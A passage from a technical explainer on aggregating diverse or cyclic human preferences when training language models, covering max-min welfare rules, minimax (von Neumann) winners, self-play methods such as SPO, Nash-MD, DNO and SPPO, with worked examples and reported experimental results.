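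Projection methods extend the idea to other welfare functions. The developer sets a target, such as a minimum value for every group. The method finds the point nearest the current values that meets the target, and uses the direction from the current values to that point as the next set of weights. If two groups have values of 0.9 and 0.1 and the minimum is 0.4, all the weight goes to the second group. Each round needs only a policy for fixed weights, which the product formula supplies. Zhong and colleagues credit Xiong and Singh (2025) with an efficient framework of this kind, which avoids repeatedly optimising different non-linear welfare functions.

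### Objections to protecting the worst-off group

Wang and colleagues point out that, under a max-min rule without normalisation, a group whose rewards are below every other group's on every response will largely determine the policy. If a group's annotators choose at random, its fitted reward is the same for every response. If that reward is also the lowest of any group's, no policy can raise the minimum. With a KL penalty, the best max-min policy is then the reference model, and the other groups gain nothing from training.

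Normalising the rewards reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the reference model produces two responses, A and B, equally often, $\beta = 0.1$, and one group values A at 0.3 more than B. A policy tailored to that group produces A 95% of the time. If we add a group that chooses at random, the normalised max-min policy produces A about 79% of the time, because the method treats the random group as if it preferred the reference model's behaviour.

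Group-robust DPO has a similar problem. A group that chooses at random has an average loss of at least 0.69 under any policy, while a group that makes the same choice 90% of the time can reach an average loss of 0.33. The algorithm will keep adding weight to the random group even though no training could help it. It would be sensible to reweight by the difference between each group's loss and the lowest loss achievable for that group alone.

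Tiny groups raise a related worry, since max-min training may optimise hard for a reward estimated from very few comparisons. Pessimistic versions of the welfare rules allow for this uncertainty, at a cost in data. Ramesh and colleagues offer a simpler safeguard, which is to mix the worst-case loss with an average:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi),$$

where the $\mu_g$ are fixed weights. With five equally weighted groups and $\chi = 0.3$, no group's weight can exceed 44% or fall below 14%.

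They accept that average quality may suffer, and they offer the same formula as a way to manage that risk. In the A, B, C example with B at 0.4, choosing B raises the lowest value from 0 to 0.4 but reduces the average from 0.5 to 0.4. Some people would make that trade and others wouldn't, and a developer can compromise by setting $\chi$ or $\alpha$ between the extremes. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose $\chi$. The Tulu2-7B results show no loss for the majority, but 50 prompts were too few to detect a small one.

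A harder objection to answer is that the result depends on how people are divided into groups. Splitting a group into two identical halves doubles its weight under utilitarian and Nash welfare, if every group counts equally, but has no effect on egalitarian welfare. Separating people who disagree can completely change the egalitarian result, because the larger group's average may have hidden a badly served minority. The GlobalOpinionQA test represented each country by its most common answer, so the method could not protect people who disagreed with that answer.

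Zhong and colleagues assume that the groups, their weights and whose preferences are admissible are all decided outside the method, which at least makes clear that someone has to decide them. Without such a decision, a group that wants abusive answers would have the same claim under max-min training as a group that wants answers in plain language. Developers can test how much the decision matters by repeating the weight calculation with other plausible divisions into groups, which takes little compute once they have trained the policies. Annotators who know the rule are also likely to have reasons to misreport their preferences.

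## Choosing a policy when preferences are cyclic

The welfare rules need a reward function for each group. A developer may not have these functions, either because nobody recorded who made each comparison or because individual annotators have cyclic preferences. The developer then has only the pooled preference margins, and the minimax winner is one way to choose a policy from them.

### The minimax winner

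A minimax winner is a probability distribution $p$ over responses that satisfies

$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,y') \ge 0 \quad \text{for every response } y'.$$

If a policy draws its responses from $p$, annotators prefer no other response, or random mixture of responses, to the policy's more than half the time. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that such a distribution exists because the margins are antisymmetric. For a short list of responses, a standard linear program finds it.

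Suppose annotators prefer A to B by 60 to 40, B to C by 70 to 30, and C to A by 80 to 20. The margins are

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.2 & -0.6 \\ -0.2 & 0 & 0.4 \\ 0.6 & -0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every fixed answer loses to something. A policy that always answers A loses to C by 80 to 20, one that always answers B loses to A by 60 to 40, and one that always answers C loses to B by 70 to 30. The minimax winner plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and its average margin against each response is zero:

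$$\begin{aligned} \text{against A:}\quad & \tfrac12(-0.2) + \tfrac16(0.6) = 0 \\ \text{against B:}\quad & \tfrac13(0.2) + \tfrac16(-0.4) = 0 \\ \text{against C:}\quad & \tfrac13(-0.6) + \tfrac12(0.4) = 0 \end{aligned}$$

In Swamy and colleagues' formula for any cycle of three responses, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the probabilities of A, B and C are in the proportions 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. C has the lowest probability even though it has the biggest victory in the cycle. Because C beats A so heavily, a rival would favor C, and the policy needs a high probability of B to counter that.

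Training on a pooled reward model cannot produce this policy. B and C both win 55% of their comparisons on average, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison scores them equally. If the reference model produces all three responses equally often, the trained policy answers B and C equally often, whatever the weight on the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$ it hardly ever answers A, and a policy that always answers B beats it in about 60% of comparisons. Swamy and colleagues use a different cycle to prove that neither RLHF nor DPO finds the minimax winner in general.

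An annotator with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so if every annotator had one, the three percentages would add up to at most 200. They add up to 210, so at least a tenth of the annotators must have made cyclic choices themselves. The minimax winner still exists, because its definition uses only the margins.

### When a reward function does exist

If some reward function ranks the responses as the majorities do and puts one response on top, that response is a Condorcet winner. The minimax winner always picks it, because any distribution that sometimes picks another response loses to it. Maximising the reward without a KL penalty gives the same policy.

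However, this reward must match the majority preferences, and the fitted reward may not. In the earlier example with five annotators, the Bradley–Terry model ranked A first even though majorities preferred C to both other responses, while the minimax winner always outputs C.

The agreement also depends on which policies the developer can choose from. Dudík and colleagues treat whole policies as the options and average the margin between two policies over all prompts. Policies can then form a cycle even if one person with fixed rewards judges every answer. The table of three people in the first section gives an example if its columns are read as three equally common prompts and each row as the rewards for one policy's answers. Policy A gives a better answer than B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, although all three policies have an average reward of 5. The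 cycle doesn't matter if the developer can train a policy that gives the best answer to each prompt, since that policy beats or ties the others on every prompt. With a less flexible set of policies, the minimax winner and the reward-maximising policy can differ.

### From voting theory to machine learning

Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965, in a version that counts only which response wins each pair, not by how much. In the cycle above, his version plays each response a third of the time, and either B or C would beat that mixture by about 53 to 47. Peter Fishburn proposed the idea independently in 1984, allowed the size of each majority to count, and named the distributions maximal lotteries. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) credits him with the first in-depth study. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have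 since rediscovered the idea or a variant of it.

Dudík and colleagues, who named it the "von Neumann winner", also tested how often a Condorcet winner exists, using 136 ways of ranking web search results. As they compared more rankers at once, the chance that one beat all the others dropped rapidly. The clicks used to compare the rankers came from a simulated user looking for general information on a broad topic, so the test shows that Condorcet winners can easily be missing but does not measure how often they are missing in human data.

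### Merging data and adding responses

The minimax winner is population-consistent, which means that if a distribution $p$ is a winner for each of two sets of annotators, it is also a winner for their combined data. This holds because $p$ has no negative average margin against any response in either dataset, so it has none in a weighted average of the two. The combined data may also have other winners.

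Cloning-consistency concerns near-duplicates. Suppose a developer adds B′, a paraphrase of B that does exactly as well as B against A and C but loses to B itself by 60 to 40. The minimax winner still gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and gives B′ zero. If annotators were evenly split between B and B′, the two would share B's probability of 1/2. A pooled reward model's ranking can change when paraphrases are added. Adding B′ would put B first, and adding a paraphrase of A would put C first.

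*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that no rule without randomisation satisfies both population-consistency and cloning-consistency, provided that ties are rare. It also proves that the minimax winner is the only random rule that satisfies population-consistency and a stronger version of cloning-consistency. Under the stronger version, the rule must divide probability among a set of clones in the same proportions as if they were the only options. The proof describes the population by the share of people holding each ranking, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorems to any finite number of voters. The set of possible responses must still be infinite; for finite sets, other rules can satisfy both properties.

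Neither property prevents a new response that is not a paraphrase from changing the policy. If A and B were the only options, the minimax winner would always answer A. Adding C raises B's probability from 0 to 1/2, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a third option raises another's probability from 0 to 1/3. Whether this is a defect is debatable, because the new response shows that A is easy to beat. But the result can depend on which responses a developer happens to sample.

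*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) points out that small changes in the population can also have large effects. Suppose A's lead over B shrinks to 51–49. The minimax winner then answers A 39% of the time, B 59% and C 2%. If two more people in a hundred switch to B, B beats both rivals and the minimax winner always answers B. Keeping the old distribution would do little harm, since it would lose to B only by about 51 to 49, but users would notice the switch to always answering B. The same paper proposes a robust version of the minimax winner that optimises for the worst case over a range of plausible population mixes.

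### Comparison with the Copeland winner

The Copeland rule, which picks the response that beats the most rivals, also selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. In the worked cycle, each response beats one rival, so all three tie. Adding an exact copy of A gives C a second victory, so C wins.

The rules can choose entirely different options. Dudík and colleagues construct five options for which the minimax winner plays each of the first three a third of the time. It never plays the fourth, even though the fourth beats three of its four rivals, more than any other option, and has the highest Borda score. The fourth beats the second and third by only 60 to 40 and loses to the first by 75 to 25. A developer who wants a response that usually wins would choose the fourth, while one who wants a policy that no rival can exploit would not rely on it.

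The minimax winner seems to exclude every Copeland winner only rarely. In more than 99.9% of the sets of search rankers that Dudík and colleagues sampled, it gave some probability to at least one of them.

(Swamy and colleagues describe reward models as finding something akin to a Copeland winner, but the formula they print adds up margins instead of counting victories, which gives the Borda ranking.)

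### Self-Play Preference Optimization

A linear program needs a complete table of margins, and no one can write that table for every response a language model might give. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), the algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, approaches the minimax winner by sampling:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Compare them in pairs, using annotators or a model trained to predict their preferences.
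3. Give each response a reward equal to its average win rate against the others.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to make the higher-reward responses more likely, then start again with fresh samples.

An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score throughout training. In SPO, the score depends on what the policy currently produces, so a response that beats today's favourite loses its advantage once the favourite changes. If the list of responses is short, the update is

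$$p_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; p_t(y)\, e^{\eta M(y,\,p_t)},$$

where $M(y,p_t)$ is the average margin of $y$ against the current policy and $\eta$ is the step size. (Win rates would give the same update with a different step size.)

In the worked cycle, if the policy starts with equal probabilities, A has a reward of −0.13 while B and C each have 0.07. With $\eta = 1$, A's probability falls to 29% and the other two rise to about 35.5%. In the next round B has the highest reward, because the policy now plays C more often and A less often. As B becomes common, A's probability starts to rise again. If the policy reached probabilities of exactly 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 for A, B and C, all three rewards would be zero and the updates would stop.

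### Why one player is enough

Dudík and colleagues trained two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other. This is awkward for large neural networks, because the developer has to keep two models in memory and training against an opponent is often unstable. The proof by Swamy and colleagues that one copy is enough needs only antisymmetry:

1. Start two copies of the same learning algorithm from the same distribution, so that $p_1 = q_1$.
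2. In round $t$, the first copy receives a reward of $M(y,q_t)$ for response $y$. The second copy gains whatever the first loses, so its reward for $y$ is $-M(p_t,y)$. By antisymmetry, this equals $M(y,p_t)$.
3. If $p_t = q_t$, the two copies therefore receive identical rewards. They run the same algorithm on the same history, so they make the same update and $p_{t+1} = q_{t+1}$. If the algorithm uses random numbers, both copies can share them.
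4. The copies start out equal, so they stay equal. The developer can delete one and let the other play against itself.

Let $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$ be an upper limit on the algorithm's total regret over $T$ rounds, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_1, \dots, p_T$. Theorem 2.3 states that $\bar p$ is within $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ of a minimax winner. With one player, the proof takes a single line. By the definition of regret, for every response $y$,

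$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} M(y,p_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} M(p_t,p_t) \;=\; T\,M(y,\bar p),$$

because a policy always ties with itself and the second sum is zero. No response therefore beats $\bar p$ by a margin of more than $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$. The theorem has twice that figure because it adds together what each of the two players could gain.

Any no-regret algorithm works. With the exponential update, the theorem's bound is $8H\sqrt{\ln K/T}$, where $H$ is the number of successive choices in a response, $K$ is the number of options at each choice, and $T$ is the number of rounds. For a single choice among three responses, about 7,000 rounds guarantee that $\bar p$ wins at least 47.5% of comparisons against any rival. For a text of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, the same guarantee requires nearly 700 million rounds. The bound therefore gives little practical assurance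 for language models, though it may be very pessimistic. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) studies language-model training that also relies on the single-player idea. Most such methods add a KL penalty.

The symmetry argument applies to one table of margins at a time, but a developer might want a policy that no rival beats on the worst of several criteria, such as accuracy and tone. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) explains that von Neumann's theorem fails in this case because it matters which player chooses first, and that self-play does not carry over directly.

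### Clear winners and single comparisons

The bound above shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, but Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate, close to $1/T$, when preferences have a clear winner. Once the best policy is ahead, each round cuts the probability of every other policy by a roughly constant factor, so total regret hardly grows.

They present this as the case in which a reward function exists, but the theorem also requires that the best policy beat every other by some margin $\Delta$ and that no two of the others differ by more than $\Delta$. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, and both beat a very poor response C by 90 to 10. A reward function could rank these three, but the condition fails because B beats C by a margin of 0.8 and A beats B by only 0.2. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of policies, so it is useful only when there are few.

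The basic theorem assumes that the developer knows every response's average margin against the current policy. In practice, each round may provide only one comparison between two sampled responses, which is called bandit feedback. The extension to this setting weights each result by the inverse of the policy's probability of producing the response, so a response with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. The estimated rewards are then correct on average, and as long as the policy also tries every option occasionally, the average policy still approaches a minimax winner at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. However, the estimates are noisy, and one lucky win by a rare response can shift the policy a lot. The proof covers only a finite list of policies.

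### Experiments on simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on a choice among three options and on simulated robots that learn to move. A program generated all the preferences by comparing two runs at a time, without human annotators or language models.

The baseline learned a Bradley–Terry reward model and used the same reinforcement learning algorithm as SPO. Unlike the standard pipeline, it kept collecting comparisons and updating the reward model throughout training. This made it harder to beat, since freezing the reward model partway through consistently worsened its results. The team ran the robot experiments with 10 random seeds and four kinds of preference.

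| Preference | How the program chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum reward | The run with the higher true reward wins | SPO learned as fast as the baseline or faster |
| Noisy | As above, but the program reverses some choices at random | SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others |
| Non-Markovian | The higher reward wins, subject to a limit on what the robot earns in the last quarter of the run | SPO consistently learned to earn more early on; the baseline often did not |
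| Cyclic | Majorities or a rule that runs in a circle | SPO came close to the minimax winner on three options; the baseline usually settled on one option |

The first result is the most surprising, since a reward function fits those preferences perfectly. SPO also used fewer comparisons there, about 1 million against 2.5 million, although the team had not tuned either method to reduce that number. Collecting that many comparisons from people during training would be expensive. The result with noisy preferences favors the reward model. A reward model averages over many past comparisons, which cancels some of the noise, and SPO as tested has nothing that does this. Human annotators often disagree, so this weakness could matter more in practice than the gains elsewhere.

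The third result partly reflects how the team built the baseline. The baseline's reward model scored each moment of a run separately and added up the scores, so unlike a model that scores whole runs, it could not represent a rule that applies only to the last quarter.

For the cyclic test on three options, the team combined three populations in different proportions and trained each method for 50 million steps. SPO's average choices almost matched the exact minimax winner across the proportions. The reward model forced the options into a ranking, and the policy typically ended up choosing one option nearly all the time. Updating the reward model less often led the policy to settle early on an arbitrary option, and updating it more often made training unstable. This instability matters because, in principle, very frequent updates should make a reward model behave like SPO.

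The cyclic robot test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. A run lost to any run that finished within 45 degrees ahead of it around a circle, and runs that finished further from the centre did better, up to a threshold distance of 10. The minimax winner should therefore spread its end points evenly around the circle. During training, SPO's robot repeatedly travelled all the way round at a radius of about 10, which matches that pattern on average. Nobody could compute the exact minimax winner for comparison, and the team reports no reward-model result for this task. The program gave both runs full marks for distance if both passed the threshold, so the preferences did not exactly meet the theorem's requirement of antisymmetry.

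### Is the average policy usable?

The theorem's guarantee applies to the average over training, but developers usually deploy a single trained policy. In the Ant experiment, the robot favoured a particular direction at any one time, and only the average over training covered the circle.

With the exponential update, the individual policies do not merely fail to settle. If the minimax winner plays every response and ties with each, as in the worked cycle, every update moves the policy further from it. The change in the KL divergence from $p^*$, the minimax winner, to the current policy is

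$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\,p_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\,p_t) \;=\; \ln \sum_y p_t(y)\,e^{\eta M(y,\,p_t)} \;\ge\; 0.$$

The right-hand side is never negative because the rewards average to zero under the current policy and the exponential function curves upwards. In the worked cycle, the first update raises the divergence from 0.087 to 0.092. The policies keep circling the winner at a growing distance, but their average approaches it if the steps are small enough.

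A developer could save many versions of the policy and pick one at random for each prompt, which reproduces the average exactly but takes a lot of storage. Averaging the networks' weights does not give the same result. In the robot experiments, SPO instead returns the single policy that scores best on validation data, but the theorem does not cover that policy. Swamy and colleagues suggest replacing the update with one whose latest policy converges, such as optimistic mirror descent. The KL-penalised methods for language models mostly take a similar approach.

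### Is randomising acceptable?

The objection to tossing a coin between two groups' favourites also applies to this lottery. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but think it more reasonable for a group that votes repeatedly on where to meet. Language models look more like the second case, since they answer huge numbers of prompts and their output is already partly random. But a lottery could give conflicting advice to two people who ask the same thing.

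The minimax winner often randomises little or not at all. It never plays a response if everyone prefers some other response to it, and if there is a Condorcet winner, it always plays that response. Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that most real elections have a Condorcet winner. In more than a million sets of search rankers, Dudík and colleagues found that the minimax winner never used more than five rankers and usually used one or three.

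In a true cycle, though, whichever response the lottery picks, a majority would have preferred another specific response, despite the 50% guarantee. In the worked cycle, 80% prefer C to A, 60% prefer A to B, and 70% prefer B to C. A developer who wants one predictable answer could choose the response whose worst defeat is mildest, which is B, since it loses to A by 60 to 40. Always answering B gives up the guarantee of winning half of all comparisons and, by the theorem of Brandl and colleagues, at least one of the two consistency properties. That may be acceptable for a question on which people expect the same answer every time. Neither choice accounts for how strongly the losing side feels, so whether either one protects minorities is a separate question.

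## Training language models towards a minimax winner

SPO's robot experiments relied on a program that could compare any two runs on demand. Language-model training generates hundreds of thousands of new responses, far more than annotators can compare, so developers train a network to predict people's comparisons. They also choose which game the policy should solve and an update rule that approaches the solution.

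### Predicting comparisons instead of scores

A preference model takes two responses to the same prompt and outputs $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the chance that a random annotator prefers the first, whereas a reward model scores one response at a time. Munos and colleagues built a preference model by prompting a language model to choose the better of two summaries, converting one of its outputs into a probability, and training it on 92,820 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The preference model's predictions for three pairs need not agree with a ranking, so it can represent a cycle.

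On held-out comparisons, their three-billion-parameter preference model reached about 78% accuracy, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. The preference model takes both summaries as input at once, which could simply make them easier to compare, so the gap may have nothing to do with cyclic preferences.

A preference model also depends less than a reward model on how developers sample pairs of responses. With unlimited data, its best prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first response, however often that pair was sampled. With limited data, it will still be unreliable on pairs unlike those it was trained on.

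The main drawback of a pairwise preference model is the compute it needs. A reward model scores 64 responses in 64 passes, but comparing every pair takes 2,016. The preference model's prediction may also change when the two responses swap places, which breaks the antisymmetry that the game needs. Averaging the predictions from both orders restores antisymmetry but doubles the number of passes.

The General Preference Model is a cheaper alternative that can still represent cycles. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the network reads each response once and outputs a vector $v$ of $2d$ numbers. The log-odds that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ are then

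$$s(y,y') = v_y^\top W v_{y'}, \qquad W^\top = -W.$$

In two dimensions, this score is proportional to the sine of the angle between the vectors, so three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next.

Two dimensions are not enough if a fourth response beats all three. The responses it beats must all lie in the half-circle on one side of it, where the sine orders vectors consistently, so they cannot form a cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that representing a cycle together with a response that beats all its members takes at least four dimensions. They also prove that, for any fixed number of dimensions, no such response can exist for some cycles.

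An experiment tested this on synthetic preferences in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth was preferred to all three. The models first learned to identify the fourth response, which raised accuracy from 50% to about 75%. They then began to learn the cycle, except for the two-dimensional model, which did not learn it.

Their remedy, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary reward:

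$$s(y,y') = r(y) - r(y') + v_y^\top W v_{y'}.$$

The model uses the reward for the overall ranking and the vectors for departures from it. With a reward and two-dimensional vectors, it learned to pick the dominant response faster than the four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy.

On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly asks a model to pick the best of four responses, the gains were small. The hybrid averaged 57.6% with the language model Gemma-2B, against 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the best General Preference Model. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 71.0%, against 70.1% for both alternatives. The benchmark does not measure cycles, so these results mainly show that the hybrid's extra flexibility does not lower its scores.

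### The game with a KL penalty

In Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), both players pay for moving away from the reference model:

$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The developer looks for the policy that maximises the minimum of $P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi')$ over all rivals $\pi'$. At the solution,

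$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)/\beta}.$$

This is the RLHF formula with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the policy itself. Win rates can differ by at most 1, while rewards in RLHF can differ by much more, so the same $\beta$ usually keeps the policy closer to the reference policy in NLHF than in RLHF.

Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has only one solution, whereas a game without the penalty can have many. In a zero-sum game, if $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are both equilibrium strategies, each is a best response to the other and to itself. The KL penalty makes each player's objective strictly concave, so there is only one best response to any opponent, and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ must be the same.

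The penalty also changes which policy wins. In the earlier example of a cycle, the minimax winner plays A, B and C with probabilities of 33%, 50% and 17%. If the reference model produces all three equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the solution becomes 24%, 48% and 28%. A policy that always answers B beats it about 53% of the time, so the 50% guarantee no longer holds exactly. In general, the solution's win rate against a rival can fall below 50% by at most $\beta$ times that rival's KL divergence from the reference model.

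When two equal groups want opposite things and every pair ties, the penalty makes the reference model the unique solution. Training then keeps whatever the reference model already did instead of finding a compromise between the groups.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium shifts more smoothly than the RLHF policy when the mix of annotators changes. In their example with three types of annotator, RLHF switches abruptly from one response to another as one type's share passes a third, while the equilibrium probabilities change gradually. But this comparison leaves out the KL penalty. With a penalty, the RLHF policy would also change gradually.

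### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues reach the solution with an algorithm called Nash-MD, short for Nash mirror descent. Each round has three steps:

1. Form an opponent by blending the current policy with the reference model: $\pi_{\text{mix}}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
2. Estimate how often each response beats the opponent.
3. Start from the blend and raise the probability of the responses that win: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{mix}}(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_{\text{mix}})}$.

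Their Theorem 1 states that each round satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; (1-\eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t) + 2\eta^2.$$

The blend pulls the policy a fraction $\eta\beta$ of the way to the solution, and $2\eta^2$ limits the damage from overshooting. Large steps make quick progress but overshoot, so the step size should shrink over time. Setting $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$ gives

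$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_T) \;\le\; \frac{8}{\beta^2 (T+1)}.$$

With this schedule, the first opponent is the reference model alone. The reference model's weight in the blend then falls to one half by the third round and to 1% after about 200 rounds.

This is a last-iterate guarantee, which means it covers the latest policy and not, as in SPO's theorem, only the average over training.

However, the bound is weak for small penalties. Munos and colleagues used $\beta = 0.008$ and 10,000 steps in their language-model experiment. Even if the theorem applied there, it would only guarantee a KL divergence below about 12.5, which allows the trained policy to behave almost entirely differently from the solution.

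Nash-MD's convergence guarantee doesn't strictly apply to Nash-MD-PG, the version for neural networks, because Nash-MD-PG takes one gradient step per round instead of solving for the new policy exactly. It also blends the current and reference models one word at a time, which only approximates the blend over whole responses, and treats the weight on the reference model as a separate setting.

### Why self-play circles and what stops it

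Plain self-play circles the minimax winner because each update responds to the current mix of responses, which has changed by the time the update takes effect. The three people from the first section are a simple case for comparing the remedies. Their minimax winner plays each response a third of the time.

We can calculate how each method changes the distance, measured in log-probabilities, between the winner and a policy close to it. The results below assume a step size of 2, a reference model that produces all three responses equally often, and $\beta = 0.1$ for methods with a penalty.

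| Method | Opponent | Change in distance per round |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | The current policy | +1.8% |
| Self-play with a KL penalty | The current policy | −17.7% |
| Nash-MD | A blend of the current policy and the reference model | −18.5% |
| Extragradient, no penalty | The policy after a trial update | −1.8% |
| Proximal point, no penalty | The policy that the update itself will produce | −1.8% |

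Plain self-play takes about 33 rounds to complete a circle and ends up 1.8 times as far from the centre as it started. The penalty prevents this by pulling the policy inwards faster than the cycling pushes it outwards.

Nash-MD adds little to the KL penalty in this example, but it has a better convergence guarantee. Munos and colleagues note that self-play with a KL penalty also has a last-iterate guarantee, but the guaranteed speed depends on the smallest probability that the reference model gives to any response, which is almost zero for long texts. Nash-MD's bound does not depend on this probability.

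Extragradient methods deal with the delay directly. They make a trial update, see which responses would beat the resulting policy, and then go back and make the real update using that information. Proximal-point methods go further and choose an update that is already a good response to the policy it produces. In practice, a developer can solve the penalised game, make its solution the new reference model, and repeat. Both approaches can reach the exact minimax winner, whereas a fixed penalty usually shifts the solution. (In this example it doesn't, because the reference model happens to match the winner.)

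### Later algorithms

Most later methods minimise a loss on batches of sampled responses instead of using reinforcement learning. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO; Rosset et al., 2024) uses the same win-rate rewards as SPO and trains the next policy so that each response's log-probability rises in line with its reward.

SPPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, is different from SPO despite its similar name. It samples $K$ responses, estimates each one's win rate $\hat P$ against the others, and minimises

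$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac12\big)\Big)^2.$$

A response that wins 70% of its comparisons should therefore gain $0.2\eta$ in log-probability. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) learns directly from pairs of responses, without estimating each response's win rate.

| Method | What the theory covers | Main cost per round |
|---|---|---|
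| Nash-MD | The latest policy, at a rate of $1/T$ | Sampling from a blend of two models |
| DNO | The average of all the policies | Sampling and rating a large batch |
| SPPO | The average of all the policies, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Comparing the sampled responses with one another |
| INPO | No-regret learning, which covers the average | Comparing pairs of samples |
| Extragradient | The latest policy, at a geometric rate with a KL penalty | Two updates instead of one |
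| Proximal point | The latest policy, if the developer solves each game exactly | Solving a whole game |

DNO's theory also shows that each exact update produces a policy that beats the previous one. When preferences are cyclic, however, every new policy can beat its predecessor and training can still return to an earlier policy. Developers should therefore compare new policies with a range of old ones, including much earlier versions.

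All these guarantees assume that the network can represent each updated policy and that training finds it. They also measure success by the preference model's predictions, so a policy can reach the equilibrium and still exploit that model's mistakes.

### Results on language models

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD-PG on summarising Reddit posts. They trained every policy for 10,000 steps and used a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, to choose between summaries. The table shows how often each policy beat their RLHF policy in 2,000 comparisons.

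| Weight on the reference model in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference model only) | 14.8% |

A small weight did best, but the win rate fell by eight points between weights of 0.125 and 0.25 and then rose by four. Judging noise is only about 2.3 points either way, so the differences probably come partly from chance variation between training runs.

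Munos and colleagues suggest that the policy trained only against the reference model did badly because it overfitted to that opponent. Their other results suggest that it was also poorly optimised, since it scored 93.3% on the objective it was trained to maximise, while the policy with a weight of 0.125 scored 98.6%. Almost any decent summary beats a weak opponent, so the comparisons may have given the policy little to learn from.

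The team tuned the KL penalty separately for RLHF and NLHF and used a different model of people's preferences for each, and they say the experiment does not show that either approach is better. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, but they present the work as a proof of concept, so it is not evidence that the company trains its products this way.

Pásztor and colleagues later trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B on prompts from HelpSteer2. Nash-MD-PG beat a standard RLHF method in 60.7% of comparisons, but the judge was the same preference model it had trained on, which gave it an advantage. It worked best with a weight of 0.75 on the reference model, a setting that had done badly in the summarisation test, so developers will probably need to tune this weight for each task.

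The most detailed study of DNO is *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, an independent reimplementation published in 2026. It tests the practical version of the algorithm, which repeats these steps for three rounds:

1. Sample five responses to each prompt from the current policy and add one written by GPT-4o.
2. Ask GPT-4o to score all six from 0 to 6.
3. Pair responses that score at least 5 with responses that score at least two points lower. (A one-point gap is enough if the policy's response beats GPT-4o's.)
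4. Add some pairs from earlier rounds and train with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference model.

The researchers tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which a judge compares a model's answers with an opponent's. GPT-4o was both the judge and the opponent. The win rates below correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4o | Average length (characters) |
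|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 31.7% | 2,237 |
| Offline DPO on existing responses | 37.0% | 2,173 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 3,626 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, for comparison | 41.4% | 1,873 |

The smaller model, Mistral 7B, improved from 6.8% to 18.4%, while its answers grew to more than five times their original length. A three-round run required about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and took 35 to 45 hours, using four high-end GPUs for sampling and training.

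These are large gains by the study's measure, but GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers, scored all of them and judged the final results. The study cites evidence that judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. When Llama 3.1 70B did the scoring instead, the 8B model kept 62% of its gain, although GPT-4o was still the judge. Each setting had one training run, and no people judged the results.

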